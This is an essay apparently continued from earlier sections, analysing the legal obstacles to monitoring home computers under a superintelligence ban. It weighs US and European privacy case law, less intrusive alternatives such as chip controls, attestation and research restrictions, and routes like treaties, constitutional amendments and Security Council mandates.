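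Both judgments rested on much firmer evidence than a government now has about superintelligence. The Turkish authorities had a report about a particular rubbish tip, and the judges in the Swiss climate case relied on a broad scientific consensus. The Swiss judgment left the government considerable freedom to choose its methods, so a state might fulfil a similar duty over AI by controlling data centres. The duty to protect life also does not cancel other rights. In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the court said that police must respect the limits in Article 8 when they try to prevent killings.

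American supporters could not make this argument, because the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution generally does not require the state to protect people from private violence.

### Emergencies that last for decades

American judges became less deferential as the COVID-19 pandemic went on. In May 2020 the Supreme Court voted five to four not to block California's limits on church attendance. Roberts (2020), in *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*, noted that the disease had killed more than 100,000 Americans and had no known cure. He thought elected officials needed broad discretion under such uncertainty.

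Six months later, the US Supreme Court blocked New York's limits of 10 and 25 worshippers in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*. The majority said judges had to examine seriously whether such a drastic measure was necessary, and suggested the state could tie attendance to building size instead. Gorsuch added that the reasons for deferring to officials early in the pandemic no longer applied. In February 2021, in the second *South Bay* decision, the Court blocked California's ban on indoor worship but left in place a 25% capacity limit and a ban on singing. Gorsuch wrote that, after almost a year, it was too late to defend extreme measures as temporary. Kagan objected that judges were overriding scientists in a field the judges did not understand.

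These cases are an imperfect guide to monitoring. They depended largely on whether states had treated churches worse than shops, and Barrett replaced Ginsburg between the first decision and the second. But even justices who disagreed about the result expected emergency rules to change as officials learned more.

A temporary pause on AI development fits that expectation. The government can say it needs a year or two to test the danger and write permanent rules, and if the government asks for more time, a court can look at fresh evidence. A superintelligence ban is different, because Scher and colleagues expect a halt might have to last for decades, and the US bill would make the prohibition permanent. A government could renew an emergency repeatedly, as American presidents have done for more than 40 years with the one declared over Iran in 1979, but each renewal would make the emergency look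 more like ordinary government.

Timing also weakens the case for home monitoring. If the computation needed for dangerous training falls threefold a year, an ordinary PC would match MIRI's original cluster limit only after about four years. A short pause would end before monitoring homes became useful. A long ban would last until then, but by that time it would be hard to defend as an emergency measure. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could create a new emergency and justify urgent checks on the most powerful home machines. Once the breakthrough had become common knowledge, the government would need a different justification for continuing those checks.

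## Could a ban be written so that homes need no monitoring?

A government defending home monitoring in court would have to explain why less intrusive measures would not be enough. This requirement is part of the EU Charter's test of strict necessity, and the European Court of Human Rights also considers alternatives when it decides whether a measure is necessary in a democratic society.

American judges give alternatives less weight under the Fourth Amendment, which is one reason Maine's lobstermen lost. But the availability of a better method can still count against a search. In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), a patrolman stopped a car to check the driver's papers without having seen any violation. The Supreme Court held the stop unconstitutional. It reasoned that police could find unlicensed drivers by stopping people who broke traffic laws, and it doubted that random stops added much.

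An alternative helps a computer owner's case only if it would work about as well as monitoring. The government would therefore try to show how many offenders each alternative would miss.

### Controlling chips before they reach a home

The supply chain for advanced AI chips depends on unusually few companies. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that only ASML makes the machines that print them. Under their draft agreement, officials would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and would halt production wherever they could not track the chips. The governing council could also cap the number of chips made worldwide each year.

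These controls fall on a few companies, which could object mainly on economic grounds. The EU Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business, but the CJEU said in *Sky Österreich* (2013) that public authorities may restrict it in many ways.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect factory and sales controls to keep working as the dangerous amount of computing power falls, because officials would track each chip separately. They expect the controls to weaken only if somebody could build a secret chip factory. But their analysis covers specialised AI chips and leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. Officials could not track every gaming card to a monitored building without ending home computing as people know it. The draft calls only for "reasonable efforts" by governments to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, and its timetable for registering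 hardware lists "never" for a single H100.

Factory controls also come too late for chips that people already own. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million specialised AI chips to the companies that own them. They think roughly a million might remain unaccounted for.

A legislature could instead cap the speed or memory of new consumer chips, or the rate at which they exchange data with other chips, since training usually needs much faster connections than running a finished model. The draft lists similar restrictions for monitored data centres. Such limits on a home computer would reveal nothing to the state, so the owner would have almost no privacy claim.

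A fixed cap would not stay safe, however. If the computation needed for dangerous training fell threefold a year, the cap would have to drop to a ninth of its original level within two years, and faster cards from earlier years would still be in people's homes. The restriction would also burden gamers and film-makers, who are not its targets. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends strict limits on chip ownership by arguing that hampering a few people's projects with too low a limit is better than killing everyone with one that is too high. A European court would still ask why the legislature had chosen that limit.

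Governments could also buy back powerful hardware. Under the draft, owners of clusters could sell their chips to the state, or keep them in a monitored facility and use them remotely. Governments would also buy broken chips, so that nobody could repair them in secret. Remote access would work better for a hobbyist who trains models than for a gamer, who needs an instant response.

A voluntary buyback raises few legal problems, but people who plan to break the ban would be the least likely to take part. A compulsory buyback would collect more cards. Australia bought back about 650,000 guns after its 1996 ban. American owners would have a constitutional right to payment for surrendered cards, and the European Convention also normally requires reasonable compensation when a state takes property. The state would still have to find the people who kept their cards.

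### Supervising only large sites

Most research on verifying AI agreements assumes that officials would license and inspect large facilities and leave everyone else alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. It warns that checking smaller projects could intrude on consumer hardware, and suggests that its narrow scope may be an advantage because it limits government overreach. It also acknowledges that an advanced model might be dangerous even if run on a small scale.

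The earlier *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise excluded facilities too small for large training runs. But it cautioned that governments might have to monitor fairly small facilities if several could work together.

Finding small sites is the main difficulty. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents from its cooling equipment. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. Its cooling looks like that of many commercial buildings, and millions of businesses use similar amounts of electricity. The draft agreement gives governments 120 days to locate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but its timetable leaves registration of the smallest until the second year.

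Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that a well-funded developer could exceed the draft's training limit using scattered hardware that nobody had to report. In response, he proposes a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and a limit on a cluster's total memory, but does not recommend monitoring homes. He rates the burden each proposal places on other people as low or very low, and thinks research workstations with four to eight graphics processors would fall well below the memory limit. He rejects slowing consumer internet connections, which he considers an extreme burden.

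*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic about supervising large sites, and calls the assumption that advanced training happens in identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile". It also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who thinks governing computing power would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best.

An owner's lawyer could use this research to argue that governments have many untried options, but it does not show that those options would be enough once a single home computer became dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips to future research and do not assess legal barriers, while Rahman models specialised AI chips. A government would have to commission its own study of home hardware, which would also have to show that monitoring homes would work.

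### Waiting for suspicion

Officials could investigate homes only when they had evidence about a particular person. A seller might report an unusual order, or a former friend might describe a project in somebody's garage. Officials would then ask a judge for a warrant. All three legal systems accept such searches, as long as officials respect the limits on what they may examine.

Whistleblowers would be an important source of evidence. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher adds that researchers tend to write down their ideas and results, so a search may find good evidence.

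The weakness of a ban without home monitoring is that somebody working alone has no colleagues who could report her. Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would reliably uncover small projects, because they need so few people. Officials might learn of a dangerous run only after it had finished, which is a serious gap if a single success could be catastrophic.

### Reporting as little as possible

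If a government still wanted reports from homes, it could restrict what they contained. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio argued in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Lawfare, 2024) that firmware on AI chips should collect only limited information, such as whether a training run had passed a threshold, and not the training data. They predicted that companies might resist even if the reports contained nothing private. They also asked whether an agency such as the FBI should be able to record the results in a national database of chips and their locations.

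Bernabei and colleagues were writing about AI companies, and one of their examples would let firmware take snapshots of a model's weights. In a home, these snapshots would reveal a great deal. A hobbyist might have trained her model on her own diaries, and models can memorise passages from their training data. For homes, the threshold alone would be a much better rule.

Cryptography could narrow the report further. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a chip could in principle prove that it had stayed below a limit without disclosing how many operations it had performed. Scher and Thiergart discussed a secure processor that would check an AI chip's work in this way, but thought most of the methods they examined needed years of development. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues still expected robust versions to take two to five years. They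 had data centres in mind, where inspectors could also guard the hardware.

In the least revealing design, a chip would send no reports. It would count its own training operations and stop at the limit unless the owner obtained a code from the authority. Only people who wanted to train larger models would have to contact the authority and identify themselves. Rahman describes a stricter version called offline licensing, in which a chip needs a regularly renewed licence to keep working. Offline licensing would protect privacy fairly well, but it would let the state switch off somebody's computer by refusing to renew the licence.

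Neither design would detect a group of chips that worked together while each stayed below the limit. An owner might also defeat the counter without anyone noticing. Many existing chips lack the firmware for such controls, and old chips stay useful for years.

Officials could avoid touching the owner's software by putting a sensor on the power supply. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by a graphics processor and trained a detector on examples of permitted work. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the short periods of prohibited training, even when he disguised the training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate, 100 million computers used for an hour a day would produce about 11 million false alarms daily. Kimpson did not test games,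 and the method depends on an honest recording of the operator's normal work. In a home, the sensor would also resemble a very detailed smart meter, and American judges already treat collecting smart-meter data as a search.

### Stopping the algorithms from improving

All these alternatives become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms to keep consumer computers from becoming dangerous. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they worry about both gradual progress and new approaches to AI that would need far less hardware than today's.

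Their draft would restrict four kinds of research:

1. Better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would make systems much more capable or greatly reduce the computation required.

2. Methods for training AI outside monitored facilities or evading the limits on computation.

3. Advances in making AI chips.

4. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The draft's technical body would decide whether to monitor a restricted project or ban it. Countries would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not advance general AI. The technical body could change these boundaries later and might also restrict research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently.

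Each country would create an agency to stay in touch with researchers in related fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so officials could focus on a fairly small group. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and one of them could have an important idea.

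Even a successful restriction might only delay the problem. After corresponding with Scher and colleagues, Rahman assumed that algorithms would still improve by 50% a year under their agreement. At that rate, an ordinary PC would match the draft's original cluster limit in roughly 9.5 to 12.5 years instead of about four, or somewhat sooner if consumer chips also improved. The delay would be valuable, but the halt might have to last for decades.

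### Exchanging privacy for scientific freedom

Under this plan, most people's computers could stay private, but researchers would lose privacy and some freedom to investigate, teach and publish. Scher lists 28 measures that could help enforce research restrictions, including reviewing papers before publication, putting monitoring software on researchers' work devices, and making researchers work in secure rooms without their own phones. He warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or excessive surveillance.

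Some of the methods would also affect ordinary people. Scher suggests using automatic classifiers to check everything users type into AI systems on monitored chips, to catch requests for help with banned research. Many AI companies already scan for dangerous requests, but if an EU law required it, users could object, as the Council's lawyers did to compulsory message scanning, that the software would examine the content of everyone's conversations. A graphics card that only counted operations would be less intrusive.

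The restrictions might not keep the authorities away from homes either. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with computing power equivalent to fewer than eight H100 chips. That is more than most consumers own, but Scher considers it too little to detect reliably. Researchers need more hardware to test whether an idea works on a large scale, which gives the authorities another chance to catch them. But as AI systems take over more of the research, somebody with the right model and enough chips might not need expert colleagues, in which case the state would again have to worry about private hardware.

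American courts would probably object more to a ban on publishing and teaching than to a yes-or-no attestation. As Mark argues, the government would need hard evidence of the danger to justify an order not to publish. But a research ban works best if it starts before anyone has shown that a home computer can do dangerous work. By the time the government had such evidence, the important algorithms might already be public.

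European law also protects research, but allows more balancing. Article 13 of the EU Charter guarantees that scientific research is free of constraint, while Article 3 prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings, which implies that some research may be too harmful to allow. The European Court of Human Rights has been more protective of what scientists say. In *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), Swiss courts had forbidden a researcher to state that food from microwave ovens was dangerous. The Court found that this violated his freedom of expression, even though he held a minority opinion. However, Hertel's paper warned of a supposed danger rather than helping anyone create one.

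A legislature could reduce the conflict by regulating experiments but not publication. It could prohibit certain training runs, refuse to fund research into more efficient algorithms, and require a licence for work on large clusters. American courts usually give the state more freedom to regulate what people do than what they say. But researchers could still publish ideas they had worked out on paper or tested on a small computer, and readers in other countries could develop them.

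On privacy alone, the research restrictions look attractive because they would place a heavy burden on thousands of specialists rather than a light one on tens of millions of owners. But everyone loses something when scientists cannot publish, including the people who would check the government's claims about the danger. In the United States, restricting research seems worse than requiring a narrow attestation that really did reveal only one fact. It looks better when compared with workload logs or home inspections, which would expose far more.

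A ban could therefore probably avoid monitoring homes for some years if it combined factory controls, supervision of large sites and warrants based on suspicion. While those measures worked, computer owners could argue strongly that home monitoring was unnecessary. That argument would become much weaker once one ordinary computer was enough for dangerous training, because no milder measure would reliably find a person doing it at home.

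| Alternative | Right it burdens most | Where it is most exposed | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on chip factories and sales | Freedom to conduct a business | EU Charter | Consumer chips and hardware already sold |
| Capacity limits on new consumer chips | Freedom to conduct a business | EU Charter | Older cards, combined cards and better algorithms |
| Licensing and inspection of large facilities only | Privacy of business premises | United States, if inspectors enter without a warrant | Small or scattered sites |
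| Buy-back of powerful hardware | Property, if compulsory | United States | Owners who keep their chips secretly |
| Warrants based on suspicion | Privacy of the home | Germany, if officials search a computer secretly | People who work alone and leave no clues |
| Attestation that reveals as little as possible | Privacy of the home | United States | Old, offline or altered machines, and groups of chips below the limit |
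| Restrictions on research | Free expression and scientific freedom | United States | Secret research on small clusters, and algorithms already published |

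## What new legal foundations could support compulsory monitoring?

If milder measures failed and judges still refused to allow home monitoring, supporters of a superintelligence ban could try to change the law that judges apply. The change they needed would depend on why they had lost. A legislature must have the power to enact a ban, and officials must be able to enforce it without violating anyone's rights. Giving a legislature a new power does not remove existing rights, though people often confuse the two requirements. For example, the US Constitution lets Congress run a postal service, but the Supreme Court held in 1878 that officials need a warrant to open a sealed letter.

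In the United States, constitutional rights are a bigger obstacle than limits on Congress's power. Congress can probably regulate home computers under its commerce power as long as *Raich*, the home-grown marijuana case, stands. Sanders and Casar propose an ordinary statute, which would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The EU might need to change both its powers and its rights protections, because its member states keep responsibility for national security and the Charter limits what the EU itself may do.

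### What a treaty adds in American law

In 1913 Congress limited the hunting of migratory birds, but federal trial courts held that it had no power to do so. Senator Elihu Root had suggested making a treaty first. In 1916 the United States concluded one with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress then passed a new hunting law to carry it out. Missouri's attorney general challenged the new law.

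In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Missouri's challenge to a federal statute that implemented a treaty protecting migratory birds. Justice Holmes wrote that a treaty followed by a statute could deal with matters that a statute alone could not, but he also noted that the bird treaty did not contravene "any prohibitory words" in the Constitution. Missouri could rely only on the Tenth Amendment, which leaves to the states or the people the powers the Constitution does not give the national government. A computer owner challenging monitoring under a treaty could point to the Fourth Amendment, which expressly prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures.

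Holmes's broad language worried many people, and Justia's *Constitutional Limitations on the Treaty Power* traces Senator John Bricker's proposed constitutional amendment to that language. Bricker wanted treaties to take effect inside the country only through legislation that would have been valid without a treaty. The Senate rejected his amendment in 1954.

Three years later, in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a conflict between an international agreement and a constitutional right. Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an Air Force sergeant, at a base in England, and a court-martial had convicted her of murder without a jury. An agreement with Britain let American military courts try such cases, and the government argued that Congress could authorise the trial to honour it. Justice Hugo Black replied that no agreement with another country can free Congress from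 the Constitution's restraints, because otherwise the president and the Senate could amend the Constitution by making a treaty.

Only three justices joined Black's opinion, while two others agreed with the result on narrower grounds that applied to capital cases. But in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), which struck down a ban on hostile signs near embassies, a majority called his rule well established.

A treaty is therefore useful mainly as a second source of power in case the Court narrows *Raich*, and even that use is not entirely safe. Many lawyers expected the U.S. Supreme Court to cut back *Holland* in *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which a woman had put chemicals on a rival's door handle. Dodge (2014), in *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, counts only three justices who would have limited the subjects of treaties, and two who would have narrowed Congress's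 power to implement them. The majority avoided both issues by reading the statute narrowly, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that preventing chemical warfare did not require the federal government to "reach into the kitchen cupboard".

The prosecutors in *Bond* had given up the argument that Congress could rely on its commerce power, and the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) notes that the question was not before the Court. To avoid repeating the prosecutors' mistake, Congress should base a superintelligence ban on both the commerce power and the treaty power.

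A treaty could also create duties that American officials could not perform. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require a country to admit international inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours and would let officials inspect anyone who left in the meantime. If the site were an American home and the owner objected, the inspectors would still need a warrant. If a judge refused one, the United States might be in breach of the treaty, because international law does not generally accept domestic law as an excuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this conflict by letting a state take account of its constitutional duties, and a superintelligence treaty would need a similar clause.

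### Prohibition and the Fourth Amendment

The United States has tried enforcing a constitutional ban before. The Eighteenth Amendment, ratified in 1919, prohibited the manufacture, sale and transport of intoxicating drinks and gave Congress and the states power to enforce the prohibition, but it did not mention searches.

Congress limited home searches from the start of Prohibition. The National Prohibition Act, as quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Carroll v. United States* (1925), barred judges from issuing a warrant to search a private dwelling unless someone was illegally selling liquor there or using part of it for business. An agent could not get a warrant merely because a family was making wine for its own table. In 1921 Congress also made it a crime for an agent enforcing Prohibition to search a private dwelling without a warrant.

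In *Carroll*, George Carroll and John Kiro had agreed to sell whiskey to an undercover federal agent in Michigan but never delivered it. About eleven weeks later, agents recognised the two men driving from Detroit, stopped their car and found 68 bottles behind the upholstery. The Court held that officers with probable cause may search a car without a warrant, because the driver could be gone before they could get a warrant. But although the ban on liquor was then part of the Constitution, Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that it would be "intolerable and unreasonable" to let agents stop every car on the chance of finding liquor.

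Agents had more freedom when they tapped telephones. Roy Olmstead ran a smuggling business in Seattle with at least 50 employees and sales of more than $2 million a year. Agents listened to the gang's calls for nearly five months and filled 775 typewritten pages with notes. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), five U.S. Supreme Court justices found no search because the agents had not entered the defendants' homes or offices. They relied on the wording of the Fourth Amendment and did not claim that the Eighteenth had weakened it. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, warning against "men of zeal, well-meaning but without understanding". In *Katz*, the Court later accepted his broader view of privacy, as the National Constitution Center explains.

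Taft pointed out in *Olmstead* that Congress could protect telephone calls by making intercepted messages inadmissible in federal trials. Congress restricted interception in 1934, and three years later the Court held that the restriction applied to federal agents. Legislation therefore protected callers three decades before *Katz* did.

An amendment that only banned superintelligence and let Congress enforce the ban would probably work as the Eighteenth Amendment did. It would settle any doubt about federal power over a hobbyist's machine, but the hobbyist could still object to a search. To remove that objection, the amendment would have to expressly address searches.

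### Amending the US Constitution

Black wrote in *Reid* that if the country's foreign commitments no longer fitted within the Constitution, Americans could amend it, but judges could not invent exceptions. Apart from a temporary protection for the slave trade, the Heritage Foundation's *Article V* identifies only one limit on the content of amendments, which is that each state keeps its equal vote in the Senate. An amendment could therefore change any part of the Fourth Amendment.

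An amendment would have great difficulty getting enough votes. According to Annenberg Classroom's *Article V*, 67 senators and 290 representatives must support a proposal, or 34 states must ask for a national convention to propose one. Then 38 states must ratify it, so 13 can block it. Montana, which already has a right-to-compute law, would be a likely no vote. State legislatures have ratified every amendment except the repeal of Prohibition, which special state conventions ratified, according to EBSCO's *Constitutional amendment process*.

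The states can ratify a constitutional amendment quickly if enough people want it. In 1971 they took about 100 days to ratify the one that lowered the voting age to 18. But Americans have never used an amendment to narrow a right in the Bill of Rights. In 2006 a proposed amendment to let Congress punish flag burning fell one vote short in the Senate.

The drafters would also have to decide whether to put a numerical limit in the amendment. Suppose the amendment let Congress require computers to report whether they had exceeded a fixed number of AI operations, and declared that such a report was not an unreasonable search. As algorithms improved, the limit would become too high, and changing it would require 38 states to ratify another amendment. If the amendment instead let an agency set the limit, voters would be giving up a right without knowing how many computers the agency might eventually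 cover. A reasonable compromise would be for the amendment to fix what a computer can be required to reveal and let Congress decide which computers must reveal it.

### Changing or leaving the European Convention

A state that wanted to escape Article 8 permanently would have three options, all difficult. The first is a reservation, which excludes or limits a particular treaty duty. Article 57 of the Convention allows a state to make one only when it signs or ratifies, and only for a law already in force, so existing members can no longer do so. Reservations also cannot be general. In *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), the Strasbourg court found that a Swiss declaration about fair trials was an invalid reservation and held Switzerland to the full duty.

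The member states could instead amend the Convention through a protocol, but all 46 would have to ratify a change to Article 8. Russia alone held up the 2004 reform of the court's procedures for more than three years. Some governments might hope to persuade the court with a political declaration, but it would not bind the judges.

Finally, a state can withdraw from the Convention by giving six months' notice, once it has been a member for five years. It remains responsible for anything it did before it left. Greece withdrew in 1969, when its military government faced findings of torture, and rejoined in 1974 after that government fell. The Convention does not expressly forbid a state from withdrawing and immediately rejoining with a reservation for computer monitoring, but the court could well treat this as an abuse, and the other states might refuse to readmit the country.

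Leaving the European Convention on Human Rights would also achieve little for an EU member. The EU Charter would still protect private life at least as well as the Convention does, and the EU treaties treat Convention rights as general principles of EU law. Britain is outside the EU, but the 1998 peace agreement for Northern Ireland commits it to letting people there enforce Convention rights in court. A derogation would be much simpler than leaving, but it is available only in an emergency.

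### Changing the EU treaties

The Charter has the same legal rank as the EU treaties, so an ordinary regulation cannot override it. A national government, the European Parliament or the Commission can propose a treaty change, and a simple majority of national leaders can agree to consider it. But all 27 governments must then accept the text, and every member state must ratify it under its own constitution. Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and approved it only in a second referendum in 2009.

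The governments would have to decide whether to extend the EU's powers, limit the Charter, or do both. A new power to protect Europe from dangerous AI would let the EU order reporting in a country whose own government saw no threat. But the CJEU would still review whether the reporting was proportionate. To prevent that review, the governments could add a protocol saying that a defined attestation is compatible with the Charter.

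EU member states that wanted an exemption from the Charter of Fundamental Rights would have to word it very clearly. Poland and Britain obtained a protocol to the Lisbon Treaty that many politicians described as an opt-out from the Charter. In *N.S.* (2011), a case about asylum seekers, the CJEU held that the protocol did not exempt either country from complying with the Charter.

National constitutional courts could resist even if all governments agreed. Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution bars amendments that would affect human dignity or certain basic principles of the state, and another article applies the same limit to EU treaty changes. The Federal Constitutional Court protects the most intimate part of private life as an aspect of dignity, although Article 79(3) does not list the privacy of the home.

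Germany amended its constitution in 1998 to let police bug the homes of people suspected of particularly serious crimes. Three judges must normally approve the bugging for a limited time, and the government must report on it to parliament every year. In 2004 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment but struck down much of the statute that implemented it, because it did not require police to stop listening to intimate conversations. Two judges thought the amendment itself was unconstitutional.

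In a 2010 judgment on telephone data, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court said that the state must not completely record how citizens use their freedom, and called this part of the country's constitutional identity. A chip that counted AI operations would fall far short of such a complete record. A detailed workload log from every computer might amount to one, particularly alongside the other data that governments collect. If it did, no EU treaty change could make the log lawful in Germany.

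### A mandate from the UN Security Council

The Security Council could act much faster than 27 parliaments. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. If the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can impose duties on every UN member, and under the UN Charter those duties prevail over duties under other treaties. In 2004, it used Resolution 1540 to order all states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could order states to prohibit dangerous AI training and control the hardware used for it.

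The CJEU has limited the effect of such resolutions inside the EU. In October 2001 a UN committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people suspected of supporting al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets without telling him the evidence against him. A lower EU court held that it had little power to review a measure that the Security Council required. In *Kadi* (2008), the CJEU disagreed. It said it was reviewing the EU's own regulation, not the UN resolution, and that no international agreement could set aside the basic principles of the EU treaties. It annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi, but left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

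The EU listed him again, and he won again in 2013, after the UN had removed him from its own list. An EU regulation implementing a Security Council resolution that required home computers to report would face the same review. The resolution would help show that the aim was important, but the EU would still have to explain why the reports were necessary and let owners challenge them.

British forces in Iraq detained Hilal Al-Jedda for more than three years without charge, and Britain said that a UN Security Council resolution required it. In *Al-Jedda v. the United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights presumed that the Council does not intend states to violate human rights unless it says so in clear and explicit language. A resolution that requires states to take "all necessary measures" against superintelligence would therefore not be enough to justify monitoring that violates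 human rights.

In the United States, a resolution could not override the Fourth Amendment either. The UN Charter is a treaty, so the rule in *Reid* applies to duties under it.

### What Congress could do by ordinary statute

Changing a constitution is so difficult that a government would probably try better legislation first. A statute cannot make an unreasonable search lawful, but judges consider safeguards when they decide whether a search is reasonable. Many of these safeguards would resemble those the Strasbourg court expects, and Congress has experience with most of them.

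Judges could supervise the scheme at two stages. A court would approve the monitoring programme each year after examining its error rate and the evidence that home computers were dangerous. Another judge would have to approve any inspection of a particular machine. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already approves the rules for one large programme, Section 702, each year. That programme collects the communications of foreigners abroad, so its approval procedure would not by itself justify monitoring Americans at home.

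Congress could also set an expiry date. It did so when it created Section 702 in 2008, then renewed the programme in 2012, 2018 and 2024. But a power to demand business records, which the National Security Agency had once used to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, did lapse in March 2020 because the House and Senate could not agree on an extension. Congress could make it harder to renew monitoring of home computers by requiring new tests of what ordinary hardware can do.

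A third safeguard would bar prosecutors from using the reports in cases unrelated to the ban. If an inspector looking for a forbidden model found evidence of tax evasion, the tax authorities could not use it. This rule would make monitoring look less like a general search for crime, although some people would object to ignoring evidence of murder or child abuse. Congress could write narrow exceptions for those crimes, but each would weaken the claim that the scheme had a single purpose.

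A later Congress could remove the protections for computer owners as easily as Congress once suspended those for people who answered the US census. The law required officials to keep personal answers confidential, but in 1942 Congress suspended that protection for the war. Historians later found that the Census Bureau had given the Treasury Department the names and addresses of Japanese Americans living around Washington.

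Independent auditors could test the hardware, look for misuse and publish error rates. Their independence would need more protection than Congress has given the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. In January 2025 President Donald Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it too few members to conduct formal business. Congress might do better to use the Government Accountability Office, its own auditor, whose head the president cannot dismiss.

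Owners should also receive compensation when monitoring harms them. A false alarm might leave a freelance film editor without a computer for a week, and existing property law might give her nothing. Congress could provide a fixed payment without making her prove negligence. This would give the agency a reason to reduce errors. For deliberate abuse, Congress could copy the federal law that lets people recover at least $10,000 from the government for wilful breaches of the wiretapping rules. It could also revive the approach of 1921 and punish officials who search a home computer without a warrant.

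### Should people amend their rights for this purpose?

Supporters of an amendment could first argue that human survival is at stake. Scher and colleagues write that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but that superintelligence is uniquely dangerous. Someone who agrees might think that requiring a graphics card to report one fact is a very small burden. Justice Robert Jackson warned in *Terminiello v. Chicago* (1949) that judges who applied rights too rigidly could turn the Bill of Rights into a "suicide pact".

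An amendment would also be more honest than persuading judges to stretch the existing exceptions. Voters could see what they were giving up, and the text could contain safeguards that a frightened legislature could not remove, as the German rules on bugging do. The amendment could expire unless the states ratified it again. Americans can also reverse a constitutional change, as they did when they repealed Prohibition after less than 14 years.

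Opponents fear that the powers would outlast the danger. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency that let officials search homes without a judge's approval. When the emergency ended two years later, parliament put modified versions of several powers into ordinary law, but required a judge's approval for searches. These measures were temporary at first, but parliament made them permanent in 2021. Monitoring hardware would be even harder to abandon, because the chips would remain in people's computers after the law changed, and another government could find a new use for them.

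Justice Jackson gave the best-known version of this warning in his *Korematsu* dissent. He wrote that a military order may last no longer than the emergency, but that once judges approve it, the principle "lies about like a loaded weapon". His warning applies to stretching the Fourth Amendment at least as much as to amending it. A narrow amendment with an expiry date would do less damage to search law than a Supreme Court decision that let the state search any home if the threat was grave enough.

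However, the evidence needed to pass an amendment would reduce the need for one. Supporters could hardly persuade 38 American states or all 27 EU members to limit a right without strong proof that home computers had become dangerous. That proof would also give them a much better chance of persuading judges to accept a yes-or-no attestation under existing law. They would then need an amendment mainly to allow workload logs and inspections without suspicion, which would be the most dangerous powers to leave in place afterwards.
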